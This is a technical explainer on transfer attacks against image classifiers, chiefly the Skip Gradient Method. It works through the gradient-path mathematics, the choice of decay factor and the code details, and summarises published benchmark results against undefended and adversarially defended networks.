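# Skip-connection and feature-level transfer attacks (SGM and FIA): how they work and what they assume about model structure

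## Transfer attacks and the networks they are tried on

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet a neural network that classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered version. An image made to fool one classifier often fools another with a different design, and an attack that relies on this is called a transfer attack. The attacker doesn't need the second network's weights or outputs, and doesn't need to query it. Companies usually keep their models secret, so transfer attacks are the form of the problem that matters most in practice.

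The Skip Gradient Method (SGM, 2020) and the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA, 2021) are designed to make adversarial images transfer more often by exploiting the inner structure of the network the attacker works with. SGM gives more weight to gradients that flow along skip connections, which carry a block's input unchanged to its output. FIA tries to disrupt the middle-layer activations that matter most to the network's decision. The main question about both is whether they still help when the attacked network has a different structure, and judging that requires some knowledge of the networks.

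### Surrogates, victims and budgets

The attacker makes the image on one network, the surrogate model, and then tries it on another, the victim model. The attacker knows everything about the surrogate (a white-box setting), so it is easy to compute the gradient of its loss with respect to each pixel, but knows nothing about the victim's internals (a black-box setting). Many papers call these networks the "source model" and "target model". Transferability is how often images made on the surrogate also fool the victim. Some other black-box attacks query the victim and use its answers to adjust the image, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Skip Connections Matter*, the paper that introduced SGM, that this takes many queries and may reveal the attack.

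A perturbation budget, ε, limits how far the attacker may go. Nearly always it caps the change to any single pixel value:

$$\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $x^{adv}$ the altered one. The attack can usually change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range, and it can change every pixel by that much at once.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim returns any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is a good deal harder. The success rate is the share of attacked images that the victim $f$ misclassifies, with $y_i$ the correct label of image $i$:

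$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big]$$

Read literally, this formula also counts images that the victim misclassifies even without an attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) avoided this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* by using only images that all their models classified correctly.

### The baseline attack

Let $J(x,y)$ be the surrogate's loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Training adjusts the weights to push the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to push it up. The simplest way is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step:

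$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel value, so each one moves by the full budget, up or down. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other image within the budget would raise it more. Over a distance of 16 it is not close to linear, and the single step often misses. The iterative version, I-FGSM, therefore takes $T$ small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

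$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big),\qquad \alpha=\epsilon/T$$

With a budget of 16 and ten steps, each step moves a pixel value by 1.6. This procedure is also called the basic iterative method (BIM). Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Wu and colleagues used in many of their SGM experiments, is similar but allows larger steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever it leaves.

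MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced, adds momentum. The update follows a running total of gradients instead of the latest one:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Raw gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, so the division puts each one on the same scale before it enters the total. The factor $\mu$ sets how fast old gradients fade. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that images transferred best near 1.0. At $\mu=1$ nothing fades, and $g$ is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. At $\mu=0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. A targeted version steps to reduce the loss for the desired label.

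Their results show how much this matters. They used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and, for the iterative attacks, ten steps. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

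I-FGSM fools its surrogate network every time but transfers less well than single-step FGSM. As the number of iterations rose from one to ten, I-FGSM's success rate on other networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

Dong and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Networks trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries around a given image, which is why adversarial images transfer at all. But each network also has small regions near the image where it alone makes mistakes, and an attack that greedily maximizes the surrogate's loss can easily end up in one, producing an image that fools only the surrogate. They compare making an adversarial image to training a model. The surrogate corresponds to the training data and the victim to the test data, so a perfect score on the surrogate is about as informative as a perfect score on the training set.

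On this account, momentum steadies the direction of the updates and carries the image past such pockets. Successive perturbations did point in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM. The same paper gives another possible explanation. Steadier directions also make the total perturbation larger, because fewer pixels move back and forth, and a larger perturbation may transfer better whatever its direction. The measurements do not show which effect matters more.

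Many perturbations fool the surrogate completely, and the attacker has to choose one that depends less on details specific to that model. SGM and FIA are two methods for making this choice.

### Five designs

Most surrogate and victim models in this literature follow one of five designs, which differ in how the output of one layer reaches the next. In the backward pass, the gradient travels the same routes in reverse, from the loss to the pixels.

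VGG is the plainest. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, stacked convolutional layers with small 3×3 filters one after another, with five max-pooling layers that shrink the image along the way and three fully connected layers at the end. A convolutional layer slides its filters across the image and produces a feature map, an array of activations. VGG-16 has thirteen such layers. If $H_\ell$ stands for what layer $\ell$ does, the whole network is a chain:

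$$x_\ell=H_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$$

There is only one route through it. The gradient has to pass through every layer, and no layer offers a way around.

In the Inception module that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, the input goes through parallel 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and a pooling branch, and the module concatenates the resulting feature maps. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, by Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), introduced Inception-v3 and reduced the modules' computation by replacing large filters with sequences of small ones, such as two 3×3 convolutions in place of a 5×5, or a 1×7 followed by a 7×1. No branch in Inception-v3's ordinary modules passes the input through unchanged, since even the pooling branch ends in a convolution. The modules that shrink the grid do have a pooling branch without a convolution,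 but pooling discards detail. Inception-v3 therefore counts, like VGG, as a non-residual network.

ResNet is where skip connections come in. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had noticed that plain networks got worse with depth, even on their own training data. A plain 34-layer network made 28.54% errors on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. Their remedy was to add each block's input back to its output:

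$$y=\mathcal{F}(x)+x$$

The layers inside $\mathcal{F}$ are the residual module, and the $+\,x$ is the skip connection. With this change the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. ResNet-50, the surrogate in many transfer experiments, has sixteen of these three-convolution blocks, in groups of three, four, six and three. Where a block changes the size of its feature maps, the skip connection applies a linear projection instead of passing $x$ through unchanged.

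The addition has a direct effect on gradients. Differentiating the block gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{F}}{\partial x}+1$$

The first term is the part of the gradient that goes through the residual module, and the 1 is the part that goes through the skip connection. SGM works by reducing the first term. (The formula leaves out the nonlinearity that ResNet applies after each addition.) Multiplying sixteen such brackets together turns the gradient into a sum over $2^{16}$, or 65,536, paths. One path runs through all sixteen modules, one through none, and the rest through some.

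DenseNet also lets early features reach later layers directly, by a different operation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, gave each layer the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block, stacked together and not summed:

$$x_\ell=H_\ell([x_0,x_1,\dots,x_{\ell-1}])$$

The square brackets mean concatenation. A block of $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ connections, compared with $L$ in a chain. Each layer adds only a few feature maps, 32 in the ImageNet versions, and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The four blocks of DenseNet-121 contain 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers. Between blocks, all the maps pass through an ordinary convolution and a pooling layer that reduces their size, so direct connections exist only within blocks.

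Vision transformers drop most of the convolution. The original ViT, from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the picture into square patches, turns each into a vector, and adds one extra vector whose final state gives the classification. A 224×224 image in 16×16 patches makes 196 of them. Each layer then does two things to the whole set of vectors $z$:

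$$z'_\ell=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, which updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each patch separately, and LN is a normalisation step. Convolutional layers have built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, while ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

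### Transformers are residual too

Each of the two ViT equations ends by adding an unchanged copy of the input, which is a ResNet skip connection. The smallest model in the ViT paper has twelve layers and therefore twenty-four skip connections, eight more than ResNet-50. This is easy to overlook because papers on transfer attacks tend to group "other architectures" into one category, which mixes two separate distinctions.

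| | With skip connections | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet-v2 | VGG, Inception-v3 |
| Built on attention | ViT, PiT, Swin, Visformer (partly convolutional) | none in common use |

MobileNet-v2 is a small network for phones, with skip connections around many of its blocks. Swin restricts attention to local windows that shift from layer to layer. PiT, from *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* (2021), inserts pooling layers based on convolution, so the model works at three spatial scales as a convolutional network would. Visformer is partway between a transformer and a convolutional network. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) developed it by converting a transformer into a convolutional model step by step and testing the effect of each change. According to *A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (2023),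 it keeps self-attention only in its last two stages.

The table has no network that lacks both convolution and skip connections, and this affects what an experiment can show. If an attack made on ResNet-50 gains a lot on VGG but little on ViT, missing skip connections can hardly explain the difference, since VGG is the one that lacks them. If it gains a lot on ViT but little on VGG, the loss of convolution cannot be the cause, since VGG is convolutional. A test on transformers alone does not show how an attack performs on victims without skip connections.

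### A common yardstick

Papers in this field use different surrogates, images and baselines, so their results are rarely comparable. In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues published *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review that reruns more than a hundred attacks under one set of conditions, along with a code library, TransferAttack. The surrogate is ResNet-50 unless an attack requires something else. The images are 1,000 ImageNet-compatible pictures resized to 224×224, the budget is 16/255 (the usual 16, rescaled to pixel values from 0 to 1), and untargeted attacks run for ten steps of 1.6/255 each. Attacks that change the loss, as FIA does, or the backward pass, as SGM does, run on top of MI-FGSM unless they have their own update rule. Subtracting the MI-FGSM result therefore shows what either method adds.

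These are the success rates in per cent on the eight undefended networks.

| Network | Convolutional? | Skip connections? | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | yes | yes | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | yes | no | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | yes | yes | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | yes | no | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | no | yes | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | mostly no | yes | 11.7 | 22.5 |
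| Visformer | partly | yes | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | no | yes | 15.7 | 28.1 |

Momentum roughly doubles the success rate on Inception-v3 and on all four transformers, but the attack still succeeds almost every time on the surrogate and much less often on other models.

The benchmark also includes five defences, and MI-FGSM's success rate varies widely across them. It is 40.6% against a model trained on adversarial examples and 27.4% against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The other three defences try to clean the image before classifying it. MI-FGSM succeeds 17.9% of the time against HGD, 58.5% against NRP and 13.3% against DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues report an overall average of 38.3% for MI-FGSM, but this covers all thirteen columns, including the 99.9% on the surrogate itself. The average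 on the seven undefended victims alone is 34.3%.

Targeted attacks run for 300 steps and still transfer much less well than untargeted ones. The Self-Universality attack, for example, produces the chosen label every time on the surrogate, but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT.

In the MI-FGSM row, before SGM or FIA is added, images made on a residual network fool convolutional networks more often than transformers, with average success rates of 49.6% and 22.8%. Having skip connections, as the surrogate does, does not appear to make a victim easier to fool. VGG-16, which has none, is the easiest of the seven victims, and ViT, which has many, is the hardest. These results come from a single surrogate, and the victims differ in size and training as well as design, so the gap does not isolate the effect of convolution.

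## How the Skip Gradient Method reweights gradients

SGM came from a small experiment on ResNet-18, a network with eight residual blocks. Wu and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs using the basic iterative method with a perturbation budget of 16, then tested them on VGG19, which has no skip connections. They changed only the backward pass through the last three blocks, sending the gradient through either the residual module or the skip connection in each. Skipping the last two modules raised the success rate on VGG19 from 52.52% to 62.10%. Of the three routes they highlighted, the one through all three modules had the lowest success rate.

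The images made with the gradient that leaves out two modules worked better on another network, even though ResNet-18 uses all its modules to classify an image and that gradient therefore describes its loss less accurately. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the SGM paper by much the same group, adds that the attack gets worse if all of the gradient takes the skip connections, because it then carries too little information about the image. SGM therefore keeps every module in the backward pass and reduces the gradient that comes through each one.

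### Paths through a residual network

Let $z_i$ be the activations after block $i$ and $f_i$ the residual module in that block, so that $z_{i+1}=z_i+f_{i+1}(z_i)$.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $J$ at the start of three such blocks is a product with one bracket per block:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_0}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_3}\,(1+f_3')(1+f_2')(1+f_1')$$

Here $f_i'$ is the derivative of module $i$ at the activations it received for this particular image. In a real network each $f_i'$ is a large matrix, the 1 is the identity matrix, and the order of multiplication matters. Multiplying out the brackets works just as it does with ordinary numbers:

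$$1+f_1'+f_2'+f_3'+f_2'f_1'+f_3'f_1'+f_3'f_2'+f_3'f_2'f_1'$$

Each of the eight terms is one path back through the network. The 1 is the path that takes every skip connection, $f_2'$ is the path that enters only the second module, and the last term is the path through all three. A network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ paths, and $\binom{L}{j}$ of them pass through exactly $j$ modules.

The decomposition is exact for the gradient because derivatives at a fixed image are linear. It is not exact for the forward pass. The second module receives $z_0+f_1(z_0)$ as a single input, and because the module is nonlinear, its output doesn't split into a part for each path.

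Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) introduced this view of residual networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They also measured how much gradient each kind of path carries in a 54-module network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole network, then sent the gradient back through $k$ randomly chosen modules and took the skip connection everywhere else. The gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially as $k$ grew.

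More than 95% of the paths in that network pass through 19 to 35 modules, but they carry very little gradient. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. The ordinary gradient of a residual network thus already comes mostly from short paths, and SGM strengthens this bias. SGM can't reweight gradients this way in VGG, which has only one path.

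### The decay factor

SGM multiplies the gradient by a decay factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, each time it passes back through a residual module. For a network with $L$ blocks the modified gradient is

$$g_{\mathrm{SGM}}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L}\prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1+\gamma f_{i+1}'\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

The last factor carries the gradient through whatever comes before the first block. With three blocks, multiplying out the brackets now gives

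$$1+\gamma\,(f_1'+f_2'+f_3')+\gamma^2(f_2'f_1'+f_3'f_1'+f_3'f_2')+\gamma^3f_3'f_2'f_1'$$

SGM multiplies the gradient along a path through $j$ modules by $\gamma^j$. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the ordinary gradient. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the path that takes every skip connection remains, because it passes through no modules and keeps its full weight.

A path's weight falls quickly with the number of modules it passes through. In ResNet-50, with sixteen blocks and $\gamma=0.2$, a path through one module has weight 0.2, a path through three has 0.008, and the path through all sixteen has about $7\times10^{-12}$. The average path, weighted this way, passes through $L\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ modules. For ResNet-50 that is 8 modules without decay, 5.3 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 2.7 at $\gamma=0.2$. This average ignores the size of the derivatives. If the gradient along a typical path is already multiplied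 by a factor $r<1$ at each module, as the measurements of Veit and colleagues suggest, SGM changes that factor to $\gamma r$.

The forward pass stays as it was. The surrogate processes the image with every module at full strength, and the loss, the activations and the derivatives $f'$ all come from that unaltered run. Shrinking the modules themselves would be a different attack, because the network would then compute different activations and might misclassify even the clean image. One can write the SGM version of a block as

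$$z+\gamma f(z)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{stop}[f(z)]$$

where $\mathrm{stop}[\cdot]$ passes its argument on unchanged but lets no gradient back. The value of this expression is $z+f(z)$, as in the original network, while its derivative is $1+\gamma f'$.

All this costs one multiplication of the gradient per module, which is negligible beside the convolutions, and Wu and colleagues count it as no overhead at all. The attacker also needs no extra passes through the network. The rest of the attack runs as before, with $g_{\mathrm{SGM}}$ in place of the true gradient. For PGD the update is

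$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{\mathrm{SGM}}(x_t))\big)$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the image back within the budget. MI-FGSM and other gradient-based attacks can use $g_{\mathrm{SGM}}$ in the same way.

The SGM paper says that the decay accumulates during backpropagation, so residual gradients shrink more often in early layers than in late ones. It justifies this by saying that skip connections have already preserved low-level features well. The decay does accumulate in a gradient that reaches an early module through several later ones. But a path's weight does not depend on the position of the modules it passes through. A path through only one module has weight $\gamma$, whether that module is the first or the last.

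DenseNet concatenates feature maps where ResNet adds them, so the formula does not apply to it literally. But the same split exists. The input $x$ of a dense layer continues unchanged alongside the new maps $H(x)$, and the gradient that returns to $x$ has a direct part and a part that comes back through the layer. SGM reduces the second:

$$g_x+\gamma\,g_H H'$$

Here $g_x$ and $g_H$ are the gradients that arrive at the old maps and at the new ones.

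### A worked example

Take a chain of three blocks in which a single number stands in for each feature map, and let the module derivatives be 0.5, −1.5 and 1.0. Suppose also that the factors at both ends equal 1, so that the product of the brackets is the gradient at one pixel. The ordinary gradient is

$$(1+0.5)(1-1.5)(1+1.0)=1.5\times(-0.5)\times2.0=-1.5$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ it becomes

$$(1+0.25)(1-0.75)(1+0.5)=1.25\times0.25\times1.5\approx+0.47$$

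The sign has changed, and the path decomposition shows why.

| Modules passed | Contributions of the paths | Sum | Weight at γ = 0.5 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5, −1.5, 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.75, 0.5, −1.5 | −1.75 | 0.25 | −0.44 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.125 | −0.09 |
| Total | | −1.50 | | +0.47 |

The negative contributions come from the longer paths, which together outweigh the path through no modules until the decay shrinks them. An attack that uses the ordinary gradient lowers this pixel value to raise the loss, while one that uses SGM raises the value by the same amount. The gradient changes sign at $\gamma=2/3$, where the middle bracket is zero.

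A plain sign-gradient attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a decay that shrank the gradient equally at every pixel would produce exactly the same image. SGM changes a step only at pixels where the short and long paths contribute gradients of opposite sign and the reweighting flips the sign of their sum. With momentum, the relative sizes of the gradients also matter because they enter the running total.

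Where reweighting flips the sign of the gradient at a pixel, SGM moves that pixel against the surrogate's own gradient, which for a very small step lowers the loss the attack is meant to raise. In single-step attacks on the surrogate, Wu and colleagues found no advantage over FGSM when the budget was below about 2. At a budget of 16, SGM raised the success rate from 71.5% to 76.9% for ResNet-152 and from 81.5% to 87.7% for DenseNet-201. The gradient at the original image is a poor guide over a distance that large, and the reweighted gradient turned out to be somewhat better. With ten steps, PGD and SGM both fooled their own surrogate more than 99% of the time.

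### Choosing γ

Wu and colleagues chose the decay factor $\gamma$ by testing values from 0.1 to 1.0 in ten-step attacks. Adversarial images from ResNet surrogates transferred better as $\gamma$ fell to about 0.2, while the success rate on DenseNets peaked near 0.5 and then declined. They suggest that decay steers the attack towards low-level information, which transfers more easily, but that too much decay discards high-level class information. Their main iterative experiments use 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets. Their single-step attacks use a milder decay, with 0.5 for ResNets and 0.7 for DenseNets.

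The choice of $\gamma$ makes a large difference. For attacks transferred from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, the success rates were 26.6% for PGD, 44.8% for SGM with $\gamma=0.5$, and 57.2% for SGM with $\gamma=0.2$.

An attacker who cannot see the victim's outputs can't tune $\gamma$ on the victim, but can tune it on a second network of their own, because the best value depended on the surrogate and hardly at all on the victim. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, for example, 0.5 was the best value against both VGG19 and SENet-154, a much deeper network with skip connections.

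In the later paper, Wang, Mo and colleagues again found that a $\gamma$ of about 0.2 worked best for ResNet-50, and that the best value depended little on the victim model. But they used 0.6 in all their main experiments, as a compromise with surrogates such as Inception-v3 that tolerate less decay. Their ResNet-50 results therefore probably understate how well SGM can work with a well-chosen $\gamma$.

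### How the released code applies it

The code that Wu and colleagues released scales the gradient at the ReLUs, the nonlinear steps that set negative activations to zero, instead of directly multiplying the output of each module's derivative. They chose the ReLUs because skip connections contain none, so a backward hook on a ReLU (a function that runs whenever the gradient passes that point) affects only the residual route.

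A new implementation has to account for the number of ReLUs in each residual module. If a module has two, applying the full $\gamma$ at each would multiply the path weight by $\gamma^2$, so each should use $\sqrt{\gamma}$ to give the intended factor. In an original ResNet block, the ReLU after the addition lies on both the skip connection and the residual branch's path, so a factor there rescales the whole gradient and the sign function removes it.

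The code leaves the gradients unchanged in ResNet blocks whose skip connection applies a projection. In ResNet-50, these are the first blocks in each of the four groups, so the code applies the decay to twelve blocks, while the formula applies it to all sixteen. In DenseNet, the code applies the decay in every dense block.

The example commands in the code's instructions swap the two network names. The command for ResNet-152 names DenseNet-201 with $\gamma=0.2$, and the command for DenseNet-201 names ResNet-152 with $\gamma=0.5$, so anyone who copied them would give each network the other's decay factor. When the team reran the code, the results were close to the published ones. The success rate against VGG19 was 81.04% from ResNet-152 and 82.58% from DenseNet-201, compared with 79.90% and 82.66% in the paper.

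### The 2020 experiments

For the main tests, Wu and colleagues randomly selected 5,000 ImageNet validation images from those that all eight surrogates classified correctly. They ran each untargeted attack five times with different random seeds, using a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps of size 2. The victim models did not have to classify the clean images correctly, so mistakes they would have made without an attack count as successes for every attack.

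In the first test, $\gamma$ was 0.5 for all eight surrogates, and the victim was Inception-v3. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Surrogate | Residual blocks or dense layers | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6 | 44.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58 | 30.7 | 57.4 |
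| DenseNet-169 | 82 | 30.9 | 60.5 |
| DenseNet-201 | 98 | 36.0 | 65.5 |

SGM helped with every surrogate, least with ResNet-18 and most with the DenseNets. The paper concludes that, within a family of networks, images transfer better when the surrogate has more skip connections. The conclusion doesn't hold across families. ResNet-34 did almost seven points better than ResNet-50, which has the same number of blocks in the same arrangement, and it also beat ResNet-101, which has twice as many. The paper treats ResNet-34 and these larger ResNets as separate families because ResNet-34 has two convolutions per block and the larger ones have three. That leaves two or three networks in each family, and within a family the networks with more skip connections always have more layers too, so the effect of skip connections can't be separated from the effect of depth in these results.

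The main comparison uses the tuned values of $\gamma$ and adds two rival methods: momentum, as in MI-FGSM, and diverse input, which randomly resizes or pads the image before computing each gradient. A dash marks the surrogate itself.

| Victim | Skip connections? | PGD, from ResNet-152 | Momentum, from ResNet-152 | Diverse input, from ResNet-152 | SGM, from ResNet-152 | PGD, from DenseNet-201 | SGM, from DenseNet-201 |
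|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | no | 45.0 | 65.4 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 57.6 | 82.7 |
| Inception-v3 | no | 26.6 | 50.2 | 54.0 | 57.2 | 36.0 | 65.5 |
| Inception-v4 | no | 21.0 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 31.8 | 58.8 |
| ResNet-152 | yes | – | – | – | – | 59.8 | 86.7 |
| DenseNet-201 | yes | 51.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 | – | – |
| SENet-154 | yes | 29.4 | 53.1 | 57.5 | 61.8 | 39.8 | 72.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | yes | 19.1 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 45.4 | 25.9 | 55.0 |

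With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SGM improved on PGD by an average of 31 points against the three victims without skip connections and 30 against the three with them. With DenseNet-201, the averages were 27 and 29. So SGM needs skip connections in the surrogate, but whether these convolutional victims also had them made almost no difference to its gain over PGD.

PGD is a weak baseline for SGM because it transfers poorly. With ResNet-152 as the source model, SGM's advantage over diverse input, the strongest competing attack, was 1.4 to 5.9 points. Its advantage over momentum was larger. The root-mean-square change per pixel value was 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for momentum, so perturbation size can't explain SGM's advantage over momentum.

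SGM can be combined with other transfer attacks. With DenseNet-201 as the source model, adding SGM to momentum raised success rates by 12 to 22 points, and adding it to diverse input raised them by 12 to 21. Against Inception-v3, momentum succeeded 59.6% of the time alone and 81.5% with SGM. Adding SGM to momentum and diverse input together raised success rates by only 6 to 10 points. The improvements overlap to some extent, and a success rate already near 90% cannot rise by another 20 points. The combination of all three succeeded at least 80.5% of the time on every victim model.

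SGM helped single-step attacks much less. It raised FGSM's success rate by 1 to 6 points with ResNet-152 as the source model and by 6 to 9 points with DenseNet-201. With ResNet-152, it was less effective than a third method, translation invariance, against VGG19 and both plain Inception networks. Translation invariance smooths the gradient with a kernel, which has about the same effect as averaging the gradients of many slightly shifted copies of the image.

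The team also attacked ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 at once, a common way to make images less specific to one surrogate. They tuned the two ResNets' decay factor by attacking DenseNet-201, and DenseNet-201's by attacking ResNet-152. Even with three surrogates, adding SGM to diverse input raised the success rate from 89.7% to 94.4% on SENet-154 and from 81.1% to 88.3% on Inception-ResNet-v2.

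None of the victims was a transformer, so the 2020 results are evidence only about transfer between convolutional networks. The original ViT appeared later that year, and Wang, Mo and colleagues then tested SGM on transformers, both as surrogates and as victims.

### Adversarially trained victims

Three more victim models, two versions of Inception-v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2, were trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images made on other networks to the training data. Against these models, the attacks ran for 20 steps. These are the success rates, in per cent, with ResNet-152 as the source model.

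| Attack | Inception-v3, first version | Inception-v3, second version | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.5 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| Momentum | 24.2 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| Diverse input | 28.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 |
| SGM | 31.6 | 27.8 | 20.0 |
| Translation invariance | 45.4 | 45.8 | 38.2 |
| Translation invariance with SGM | 52.6 | 52.8 | 44.0 |

SGM alone more than doubled PGD's success rate, but stayed far below the 57.2% it reached on the ordinary Inception-v3. Translation invariance, which was designed for target models of this kind, clearly outperformed SGM when each was used on its own. Wu and colleagues concede that manipulating skip connections may not be enough against such models. Adding SGM to translation invariance raised the success rate by 6 to 7 percentage points with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and by 3 to 5 with DenseNet-201. With the three surrogates together, the combined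 method reached 87.7% on the first Inception-v3, compared with 75.0% for translation invariance alone.

The paper also says that images made on ResNet-152 transferred better to these defended models than those made on DenseNet-201, the reverse of the result for undefended models, but its figures show this only for attacks that include translation invariance. For PGD, momentum, diverse input and SGM alone, DenseNet-201 was the better surrogate. SGM from DenseNet-201 reached 41.5% on the first Inception-v3, ten points more than from ResNet-152.

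SGM's gains varied widely in later tests against other defences. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that SGM raised PGD's success rate only from 21.3% to 22.4% against Fast-AT, a quick form of adversarial training. Part of that 21.3% may be ordinary mistakes, since only the surrogates had to classify the clean images correctly. Against another adversarially trained model, with an architecture chosen for robustness, the rate rose from 4.0% to 4.5%. The gain was much larger against HGD, one of the image-cleaning defences, where the rate rose from 11.8% to 29.5%.

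## Why favouring skip connections helps, and other changes to the backward pass

Wu and colleagues believe SGM works because skip connections expose low-level information, which different networks share. Early layers detect low-level features such as edges and textures, and later layers combine them into class-specific patterns. A skip connection carries early features forward unchanged, so the gradient that returns along it should depend more on them. If networks trained on the same photographs learn similar early features, a perturbation that disrupts those features should fool many of those networks.

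This is plausible, but their experiments measure success rates, not which features the perturbation changes. SGM's advantage in single-step attacks on the surrogate itself also can't come from features shared between networks, because only one network is involved. Another possible explanation is that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide, in which case any method that removes fine local variation from it might help, with or without skip connections.

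### Low-level information or a smoother gradient

Comparing SGM with translation invariance, which smooths the gradient and ignores the architecture, is one way to separate these explanations. In ten-step attacks from ResNet-152, translation invariance raised PGD's success rate on VGG19 by about 10 points, while SGM raised it by 35. In attacks from DenseNet-201, translation invariance lowered the rate by about 3 points. Smoothing the gradient evidently doesn't account for all of SGM's improvement.

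A second kind of smoothing averages the gradient over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) ran this attack and SGM under the same conditions, with 100 steps and a budget of 16. Averaging each attack's success rates over the six or seven victims for each surrogate gives these percentages.

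| Surrogate | PGD | Noise averaging | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 43.7 | 70.2 | 74.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 39.3 | 72.5 | 72.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 52.8 | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 51.3 | 80.1 | 79.3 |

Noise averaging makes no special use of skip connections, yet it helps about as much as SGM. It takes more compute because every noisy copy requires its own backward pass. SGM did better on SENet-154 with all four surrogates, while noise averaging did better on the three Inception-type victims with every surrogate except ResNet-34. So smoothing can produce a gain as large as SGM's, but this doesn't prove that SGM works by smoothing. A cleaner test would be to add SGM to noise averaging and measure how much of SGM's gain remains.

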